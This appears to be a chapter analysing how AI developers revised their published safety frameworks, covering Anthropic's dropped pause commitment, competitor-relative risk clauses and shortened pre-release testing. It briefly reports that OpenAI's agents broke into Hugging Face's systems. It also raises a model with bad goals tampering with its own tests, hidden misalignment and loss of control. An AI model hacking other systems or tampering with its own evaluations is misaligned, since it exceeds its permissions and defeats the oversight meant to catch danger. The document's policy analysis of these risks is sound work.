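If developers are drifting in the way Dekker describes, their published frameworks should weaken in a series of small steps. Researchers have compared versions commitment by commitment and found that most changes to existing commitments weakened them. How worrying this is depends on what the developers weakened and why, and they often gave no reason.

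### Zhu's count of changed commitments

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the safety frameworks of the twelve developers that had published one. Seven of the developers had published more than one version, and Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions.

A commitment is a statement that the developer will or may do something. Zhu looked for each commitment's counterpart in the next version, then for new commitments. A change counted as material if it altered what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who acts, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a test result. Replacing "will" with "may" counted as material, but rewording a sentence at the same strength did not.

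Developers weakened, removed or relocated 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially (75%, with a 95% interval of 70% to 80%). A relocated commitment appears only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations.

Zhu also checked whether a reader of only the developer's own account of a revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, would learn what had changed. xAI published no such accounts. The other eight pairs of versions contained 392 material changes, including additions, and the accounts did not identify 64% of them on a strict reading and 30% on a lenient one. The strict reading counts a vague announcement as a failure. Microsoft, for example, disclosed that it was "adjusting" how often it updated its framework, but not that the interval between reviews had grown from six months to twelve.

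| Versions compared | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Not identified in the account (strict) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 (2024) | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 (2026) | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 (2025) | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 (2025) | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 (2026) | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
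| Meta 1.1 to 2 (2026) | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 (2026) | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |
| xAI, two drafts of February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account |
| xAI February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account |
| xAI August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account |

Three pairs of versions went against the trend. In Google DeepMind's move from version 3.0 to 3.1, 38% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. The share was 46% in Meta's revision and 25% in xAI's December 2025 revision.

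Accounts that listed more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, while length made little difference. The most complete kind of account is a redline, a copy of the framework with every edit marked. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for the largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In January 2026, California began requiring large developers to justify material changes to their frameworks. Accounts missed 60% of changes before that date and 67% after it, but there were too few revisions in either period to show the law's effect.

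### Testing the 75% figure

The 75% figure leaves out the 173 commitments that developers added. If every addition counted as a strengthening, weakenings would make up about 48% of all material changes. That calculation favors the developers, because Zhu includes statements that a developer "may" do something, and 57 of the 173 additions come from Meta's revision alone. Of the 536 commitments in the earlier versions, developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43%, roughly three times the 14% they strengthened, and left the rest materially unchanged.

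Two of Zhu's rules raise the share counted as weakened, but neither raises it much. One counts relocation as weakening, but there were only eight relocations, and the share is still 75% without them. The other counts a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Without those 54 commitments, the share is 70%.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody else coded the commitments independently of Zhu. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Zhu then decided the doubtful cases. All the reliability checks also came from Claude models working from Zhu's rules. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies under study. The checks show that different models apply the rules similarly, but not whether the rules are good. On a sample of 50 commitments, the share of weakenings was 78% and 77% in the coding by two of the checking models, and 85% in Zhu's.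 The exact percentage is uncertain, but a recount would probably still find a large majority of weakenings.

Zhu's results on disclosure are less reliable. The models often disagreed with Zhu about whether an announcement was clear or vague, and when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, the lenient figure dropped from 53% to 30%. The same distinction affects the study's most suggestive result, that accounts fail to identify weakenings more often than strengthenings (70% against 52%). On the lenient reading, that gap almost disappears (33% against 30%). Developers seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often but describe weakenings more vaguely.

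Zhu connects the vagueness to Vaughan's structural secrecy. The people who write a changelog describe the themes they had in mind and miss the individual commitments that changed under each theme. This would not make weakenings harder to spot than strengthenings, so Zhu adds a second explanation from organizational sociology, that companies tell outsiders what they have added and say less about what they have loosened. There is little evidence for it yet, because the gap between weakenings and strengthenings rests on 54 strengthenings and on the least reliable judgment in the study. Zhu does not claim that anyone meant to conceal anything.

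The count also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's doubling of its review interval counts as one weakening, and so does xAI's removal of a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Some of the weakened promises may not have been worth keeping, and judging that requires reading the changes themselves.

### Revisions at xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study, so the researchers could see which changes had lowered the scores.

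In February 2025 xAI committed to having outside experts test its safeguards by attacking them. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. It also went from committing to notify law enforcement "immediately" to saying that it "may" do so.

Google DeepMind made similar changes in version 3.0 of its framework, published in September 2025. In version 2.0, it said it would update its safety case (the argument and evidence that a model is safe enough) through further testing and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it said it "may" do so if monitoring after release made this necessary. It also replaced the names of three councils that oversaw these decisions with "appropriate governance function".

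Google DeepMind loosened one of its capability thresholds between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its safety framework. Version 2.0 applied the threshold to a model that "can or has been used" to speed up AI development substantially, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 applies it to a model that "has been used" to speed up development substantially from "historical rates". Without a number, it is harder to tell when a model has crossed the threshold. The removal of "can" may matter more, because the threshold now applies only after the acceleration has happened, and safeguards would be most useful before then. According to Zhu, Google DeepMind announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

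Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that some original commitments may have been badly calibrated, and that a company can strengthen its internal practice while simplifying its public text. But they point out that without changelogs or stated reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company has adapted its framework or weakened it. They cite version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework, which came with a long public explanation, as a better example.

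Even a disclosed change can be hard to classify. In 2026 Meta announced that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". The old version had already called for reducing such a risk to a moderate level, and the new one rules out external release unless Meta has strong additional evidence that the mitigations will withstand attack. So although the change sounds like a retreat, a reader could fairly see it as a clarification. Zhu counts it among the mixed changes.

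In March 2025, Meta replaced the text of version 1.1 of its framework without changing the version number, so someone who had downloaded it in February would have had no reason to look for a new version. The original covered models that would match or exceed the most capable existing ones, but the replacement covered only those that would exceed them.

### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) in December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 on April 15, 2025. By Zhu's count, version 2 weakened 30 existing commitments and strengthened two, the most lopsided of the large revisions. OpenAI, however, promised a sharper focus on the risks that matter most and "stronger requirements" for minimizing them in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025).

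AI Lab Watch, an outside critic, partly agreed with OpenAI. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, it judged the new version "clearly better" because the framework connected tests to safeguards more sensibly. The new version also emphasized the danger that a model with unintended goals could do harm while staff use it inside the company. But AI Lab Watch called the text underspecified and inadequate, especially on that danger. A framework can evidently become more coherent while many of its promises become weaker, so Zhu's count is not enough to show whether version 2 is worse overall.

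OpenAI disclosed a change that lets it lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the other developer has done, judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment. It must also stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

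OpenAI's list of changes omits one about derived models. According to Zhu, a footnote in version 2 says that if a model is below the "High" capability threshold, versions made from it by distillation, fine-tuning or quantization will ordinarily need no additional safety measures. In distillation, developers train a second model to imitate the first, and quantization stores a model's parameters less precisely to save computing power. Neither normally makes a model more dangerous than the original. Fine-tuning is further training, though, and can add ability in a field where the original was weak. The exemption is sensible for most derived models, but the word "ordinarily" lets OpenAI decide which ones are exceptions.

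The changelog also left out a change to outside access. In the Beta version, OpenAI said it would continue to let external researchers and governments examine its models. In version 2, it kept only a clause that left third-party evaluation to its own discretion.

OpenAI announced another rewrite of its safety framework in August 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cited early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the highest threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework on September 1, when *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had reached that threshold.

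By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and from internal use to release. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) acknowledges that these requirements slow OpenAI's releases. Comparing published frameworks would not reveal stricter rules like these until OpenAI added them to one.

### The removal of persuasion

Under the Beta version of its framework, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk. The most dangerous level was a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Under Version 2, OpenAI tracks only biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported this as OpenAI no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk.

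OpenAI's reason for not tracking persuasion was that the framework was one part of its safety work and covered only severe harms of a particular kind, and persuasion did not meet the criteria. The Decoder lists the criteria as plausible, measurable, severe, novel and irreversible. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz accepts that society has to deal with much of the problem, but does not think this excuses OpenAI from tracking it.

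Some experience supported OpenAI's decision. OpenAI had feared that people would use GPT-2 and GPT-3 for disinformation, and other kinds of misuse turned out to be more common. But those models were far weaker than a model at the most dangerous level would be, so their record is poor evidence about such a model.

In the same revision, OpenAI created a set of research categories for dangers it understood less well. Moving persuasion into these categories would have kept it under study with little effort. OpenAI removed it instead, and so no longer had a published level of persuasive ability at which it would have to act.

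Anthropic acknowledged the risk from highly persuasive models but left it out of its commitments because the company did not understand the risk well enough. Collman, Rogero and Brewer object in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that poor understanding of a risk is no evidence that it is small. In March 2026, Anthropic added preliminary risk levels for harmful manipulation to a separate compliance document. METR, an organization that tests AI models, reports in its comparison *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework also covers harmful manipulation. OpenAI's removal of this risk was therefore not part of an industry-wide trend.

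### How a rival's standards can lower everyone's

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to some baseline, such as a world without AI models. Reasoning about it is often sound. If a search engine already gives the instructions that a user asks a model for, the model's refusal protects nobody. The total risk of a catastrophe is also very hard to estimate, while the difference one model makes may be easier to test.

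A competitor's model can be a sensible baseline for security against theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if anyone can download a similar one. Google DeepMind allows weaker security for a model whose abilities do not differ meaningfully from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

Some safety frameworks consider a model's risk relative to competitors' models, which is a poor baseline for deciding how to protect the public. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organizations with frameworks referred to this comparison in some way: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some of this language was new. In 2023, Anthropic would consider loosening its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments.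 By October 2024, it would consider doing so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk.

The first version of Google DeepMind's framework had no such provision. Stelling and colleagues found none in version 2.0 either and date the change to version 3.0. However, Williams and colleagues quote a sentence from version 2.0 in which Google DeepMind says that its adoption of the protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The dependence on competitors therefore predates version 3.0, though version 3.0 may state it more explicitly.

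To use such a clause correctly, a developer has to know that the rival's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. This is hard to know, because developers struggle to measure even their own models' abilities and keep some safeguards secret. The developer must also show that lowering its own safeguards would add little risk. The added risk of deliberate misuse is small only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together.

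Suppose two developers each block 99% of attempts to misuse their models, and one of them drops to 90%. The other could then drop to 91% and still be more protective. This second drop would make almost no difference if every attacker had already moved to the weaker model. But if attackers kept using the model they knew, the share of attempts that succeed on the second model would rise from 1% to 9%. OpenAI's conditions forbid a meaningful increase in overall risk, but OpenAI decides whether there would be one.

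The reasoning is even weaker for accidents. A model that gives harmful health advice does more damage the more people use it, so a second careless developer adds to the harm done by the first. Williams and colleagues apply the same logic to loss of control. If one risky model has a 1% chance of causing it, a second could roughly double that chance.

These clauses can lower the standard of a whole industry through decisions that each look reasonable. The least careful developer sets the new baseline, and the others may move towards it to avoid a competitive disadvantage, even if none of them wants a lower standard. OpenAI's clause does not require the company to strengthen its safeguards when a rival becomes more careful, so the adjustment is mainly downward.

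The decline can also be too gradual for anyone to notice. Suppose six developers each relax their safeguards five times, and each change raises the total risk by 1% of its current level. After 30 changes the risk is about 35% higher, although no developer approved a single increase of more than 1%. The airline and its regulator made a similar mistake when they compared each greasing interval with the previous one instead of the original.

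Supporters of relative standards are reasonably concerned that a company that keeps costly safeguards while others drop theirs may lose business without making the world much safer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has warned that fixed thresholds could put careful developers at a disadvantage, though it has also warned that marginal-risk reasoning could lead to "risk creep". The concern about disadvantage supports common rules, but it does not show that dropping safeguards is harmless when another company has already done so. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two is enough to cause disease. Each mine owner can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill without the exposure at that owner's mine.

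Whether marginal-risk reasoning is safe depends largely on the choice of baseline. European transport regulators require a new system to be no more dangerous than the state of the art, which holds risk down. Meta's 2025 framework, by contrast, treated a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, neither model would qualify as critical, because an attacker could use either one.

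OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons is based on how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release cannot shift it. Once a model has crossed the threshold, the framework's clause on competitors can still allow OpenAI to lower the model's safeguards.

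## Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training or releasing models if it could not make them safe enough. By Zhu's count, the same revision weakened far more commitments than it strengthened. Anthropic defends the change as a correction of a badly designed policy, while its critics say it abandoned the promise as keeping it became expensive. The two sides agree on many of the facts, so their disagreement helps test how well a public record can distinguish learning from drift.

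### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had a safety framework. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). When a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would apply the next level's protections against misuse and theft, or wait if they were not ready. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the commitment in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*: "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

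The commitment always included an exception in case rivals were less careful, and Anthropic broadened that exception in October 2024. To use it, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The commitment was also vague about the future, because Anthropic had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

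Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards already in place. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not keep up. Now it starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

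The table compares the last version before the change with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready in time | Anthropic pauses, unless it uses the exit for rivals' behaviour | For its most capable models, Anthropic delays if it has a significant lead, or if all its rivals have strong safeguards that it cannot yet match |
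| Security against theft by states | A company commitment at higher thresholds | A recommendation for the industry |
| Thresholds for automated AI research | A model can do an entry-level researcher's job; a model dramatically speeds up AI progress | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research staff; or AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation |
| Compulsory outside review | None of the kind now planned | If a model crosses the research threshold and Anthropic has significantly redacted its report |

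Anthropic added two kinds of document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap and the Risk Report. The roadmap is a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. In a Risk Report, due every three to six months, Anthropic assesses the overall risk from its models, including some that only its staff use, and explains why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. If a decision to proceed depends largely on rivals' models being risky anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report.

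### The case for learning

Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise this type of policy in 2023 and led the work on version 3.0, says the revision was mainly a response to design flaws. He and Anthropic argue that the thresholds were ambiguous, that no company could implement the highest safeguards alone, that one company pausing alone would not make the world safer, and that the pause clause distorted the company's judgment.

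Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event that it could use to persuade governments and other companies to act. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) reports that there was no such clear event in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available before such trials finish.

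There is good evidence that the thresholds were ambiguous, but that alone does not justify removing the pause commitment. Since October 2024 Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so uncertainty was a reason for stronger safeguards. It followed that rule in May 2025 when it activated ASL-3 without being certain that it was necessary. Ambiguous thresholds could still govern Anthropic's own conduct even if they were poor tools for persuading outsiders, although Anthropic would have had to act earlier and perhaps unnecessarily.

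To show that the highest safeguards were out of reach, Anthropic cited RAND, a research institute that has defined security levels for AI models. RAND calls its SL5 level, designed to stop the most capable states, "currently not possible". However, Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry, one level lower, and RAND's remark does not show that SL4 is impossible. Karnofsky makes a stronger argument. Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to protect the models against state-backed attackers by then without pausing or severely restricting their use. But a pause clause is meant for exactly this situation, in which a model is ready before its safeguards. His argument shows that keeping the promise would have required sacrifices, and whether they were worthwhile depends on what a pause would achieve.

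Anthropic expects that pausing alone would achieve little or even do harm, because the least careful developers would set the pace of development and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. Karnofsky adds that some rivals would welcome the pause as an opportunity, and that without strong evidence of danger, the public would probably dismiss it as a false alarm. He does not rule out that a pause could someday be the best choice.

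To see how large an effect this argument requires, suppose three developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of about 3%. If one stops and the others' risks stay the same, the total falls to about 2%. To cancel that reduction, the risk from each of the other two would have to rise to about 1.5%. Anthropic's research and example might reduce its rivals' risks by that much, but its announcement gives no estimate.

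Like other reasoning about marginal risk, the argument is more convincing for deliberate misuse than for accidents. It is also less convincing when Anthropic is ahead, since a pause by the leader slows the most advanced work. Anthropic partly accepts this and still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a significant lead. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and it admits it will often lack the information to tell.

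### Who should judge whether a model has crossed a threshold?

Karnofsky's remaining argument is about honesty inside the company. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop work unilaterally. He says this created enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. His account is credible because he was close to those decisions and admitting the pressure does not flatter his employer.

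Anthropic could have kept its promise to pause and let an outside body with less at stake decide when a model had crossed a threshold. The Rogers Commission recommended an independent safety office after Challenger for a similar reason. Anthropic said that no established organizations did this kind of review. Karnofsky also worried about conflicts of interest, since many of Anthropic's staff have social ties to the AI safety community and might donate to the groups that would review their employer.

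These were real obstacles in February, but Anthropic overcame some of them within months. In October it agreed to give six employees of METR, the testing organization, access similar to its own risk team's, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions, though it can ask METR to black out information in categories defined in advance.

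An outside judge would face the same ambiguous tests, and Anthropic could still rewrite the threshold that the judge had to apply. The judge also would not make a lone pause more useful. Still, the pressure that Karnofsky describes is mainly a reason to take the decision away from Anthropic. To justify removing the pause commitment as well, Anthropic has to rely on its claim that a lone pause would not help, which is the least certain of the four.

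Some of the incentive also remains in the new policy. If Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, it may have to delay the model or submit a redacted report for outside review. Anthropic makes that judgment itself, and it revised the threshold twice in the five months after version 3.0. In February the test was whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. In April Anthropic specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it decided that a model would not meet the threshold if the overall pace of progress stayed constant, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI.

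Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual rate because researchers had run out of easy ideas, but AI tools doubled it. The overall pace would be unchanged, so it would not meet this part of the test. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration. But the company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without triggering the stronger duties, as long as the models could not replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost.

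### The case for drift

The timing is the most obvious evidence of drift. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold of doing an entry-level researcher's job, but that ruling out that a model had crossed it was becoming harder and required more subjective judgments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged Anthropic to explain how it had dealt with the danger of models pursuing goals of their own. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed both the threshold and the obligation in version 3.0 of its policy.

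Anthropic staff were discussing the change well before those two weeks. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that staff had access to early discussions in January 2025, and Karnofsky began pushing for the change that February. It is therefore unlikely to have been a panicked reaction to one model. When Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment in May 2025, some of its staff had been discussing a replacement for months.

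Earlier revisions had already made the policy easier to comply with. In 2024 Anthropic found that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that biological misuse was more likely to result from a widely shared method of bypassing a model's safeguards than from theft by the few employees capable of it. Each change had a plausible reason and reduced what Anthropic had to do. These changes resemble the small steps in Dekker's account, whereas version 3.0 was a large step that Anthropic announced and defended.

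Anthropic's critics also object that employees had presented the pause as binding. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, recalls employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast". Some said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models from state-backed hackers. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had rebuked a critic online for suggesting that the conditions for a pause were unclear. He now says he was describing the conditions, not promising that they would never change.

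Habryka is relying partly on his memory of private conversations, but Thomas supports him. Thomas says that many employees, including himself, showed poor judgment in 2023 and 2024 by making the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. So people had good reason to expect more than Anthropic delivered. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks the company should be held accountable for breaking a promise.

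Competition was certainly one of the reasons for the change. In version 3.0, Anthropic attributes its new approach to a collective action problem, while Karnofsky puts design flaws first. Barkett and colleagues suggested checking whether a revision follows new safety information or competitors' moves, but Anthropic cites both. Anthropic had anticipated competition and written an exception for it into the original policy. It did learn that governments were acting more slowly than it had hoped, which is a legitimate reason to reconsider a strategy but not evidence that the models are less dangerous.

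Critics add that Anthropic kept the promise only while it was easy to keep. That is slightly unfair, because ASL-3 required new filters and work by many teams, although Anthropic describes the burden as reasonable. But Anthropic never had to choose between the promise and a long halt, so its years of compliance are weak evidence that the promise would have held under pressure. Safe releases of weak models are similarly weak evidence that stronger models will be safe.

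Anthropic's reasoning is closer to Rasmussen's model, in which economic pressure pushes an organization towards the safety boundary, than to normalization of deviance in the strict sense. Anthropic did not argue that the absence of disaster had shown the danger to be small. But the new policy could make normalization easier later. Chris Painter of METR warned of "frog-boiling", in which danger might rise slowly without any single moment setting off an alarm, because there are no thresholds that work as tripwires.

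### GovAI's analysis and Mowshowitz's critique

Williams and Freund first reacted negatively but became more favourable as they studied the policy. They consider three options. Anthropic could keep its promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the exit, which would reward it for arguing that its own models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks. They prefer the third, partly because they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause. They do not consider whether Anthropic could keep the promise and have an outsider judge the thresholds.

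They are still concerned that other developers might copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic mostly grades its own work. They think Anthropic could also have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval for releasing models above a certain capability. They also argue that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

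Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change early was better than quietly changing the rules just before a release. But he thinks Anthropic broke promises that others had relied on, which made future agreements between companies and governments harder to reach. He would call everything in the new policy an intention rather than a commitment, because Anthropic has shown that it will revise a commitment when it changes its mind. He has promised to say publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period when doing so significantly harms its own interests. His view and that of Williams and Freund could both be right, because they mainly judge whether the new policy is better than the realistic alternatives, while he asks how much anyone should trust Anthropic's next promise.

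The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included version 3.0 in a list of reasons to doubt Anthropic's priorities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded by listing costly safety measures, including strict biological filters and a delay to its Mythos model. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz accepts that these measures were costly. Anthropic also paused external cybersecurity tests for several weeks in the summer and moved about 150 product engineers to security work, according to CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*. The company can evidently accept some costs without the old pause clause, but none of these measures was comparable to a long halt in training.

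### Risk Reports and Roadmap goals so far

If Anthropic was learning when it removed the commitment, it should be willing to declare a threshold crossed when the evidence is doubtful, report missed goals as missed, and delay a model when the company is ahead of its rivals. Signs of drift would include thresholds that keep moving as models approach them, goals that become easier, and decisions repeatedly justified by what rivals are doing.

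Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, disclosed that filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes the lapse and how it led Anthropic to downgrade its own February verdict. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people, according to San Juan 8's *La IA que preocupa a sus propios creadores*. When Anthropic rechecked the material, it flagged 1,197 conversations but found no clearly concerning use that would have given someone significant help with a weapon. It still raised its estimate of the risk because a safeguard it had believed was active was not.

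This supports Karnofsky's prediction that Anthropic would report risk more honestly if an admission did not automatically force it to stop. But the gap began in the same month as the ASL-3 safeguards, and version 3.0 described those safeguards as in place. Readers could not have discovered the gap by comparing versions of the policy.

In its August report, Anthropic also cites its experience with earlier models to support its claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful goals that its tests have missed. This is more careful than treating a good record as proof, because Anthropic combines the record with evidence from training and tests and acknowledges that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

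METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but disagreed with Anthropic about its early warning threshold, which METR thought the models might plausibly have crossed. Anthropic let METR see private data and publish this conclusion, although it had not itself found that its models met the condition for compulsory review. METR's view does not oblige Anthropic to do anything, because under version 3.4 the stronger duties apply only if Anthropic itself finds that a model has crossed the research threshold.

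Anthropic has strengthened its internal oversight in some ways and weakened it in others. In April it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In July it stopped promising fully unredacted Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance, and instead guaranteed them to at least 200 employees. Other staff with regular clearance still receive a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic explained the July change by citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information, but it relies on employees who see the full report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

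The Roadmap has a short record. By April, Anthropic had launched its planned research projects on advanced security and finished an internal report on data retention. Its goal for red-teaming (attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses) was more demanding. In February, it had only "moderate confidence" that it could build an internal method as good as all the outside participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays people for finding such weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters, but Anthropic graded the result itself. A missed goal would be a better test of the Roadmap, because Anthropic may change its goals but has said it will strive not to lower one simply because it could not reach it.

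## How testing before release has changed

A developer can test its models less carefully than before without changing its safety framework, a pattern Snook calls practical drift. Evidence of how developers actually test has to come from the people who do the testing and from the reports that developers publish with their models.

### From months to days

On April 11, 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* says testers had six months for GPT-4 but sometimes less than a week for recent models. Windows Central quotes a tester who complained that testing was more thorough when the technology was less important. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some of the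 model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

That last detail is the best argument against testing for only a few days. The comparison with GPT-4 is less fair, because OpenAI used part of those six months to add safeguards and GPT-4 was a bigger step than most later models.

OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. The Decoder reports that Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The reply is reasonable for tests a computer can run and grade, but automation helps little with tests that depend on people. In one such test, Anthropic asked experts with PhD-level training to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus with a model's help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives the results for three models.

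| Model | Time allowed | Average score (0 to 1) | Average critical failures (out of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

The groups with more time did better, even though the group with the newest model did not have the most time. Anthropic acknowledges that the groups' different conditions may explain some of the gap in performance. If so, a short trial can make a model look less dangerous than it is.

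Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively, "under time pressure", to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. The company did not think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but it warned that teams on tight schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that a model with bad goals could tamper with its own tests.

Critics also questioned OpenAI's choice of models to test. The company ran some tests on checkpoints, which are versions of a model still in development. A former technical employee called this bad practice, and OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. OpenAI's safety report on o3-mini described how an older model, GPT-4o, did on a biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for newer models. OpenAI pointed out that there is no standard requirement for fine-tuning tests. A developer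 can therefore do less of this testing without breaking any rule.

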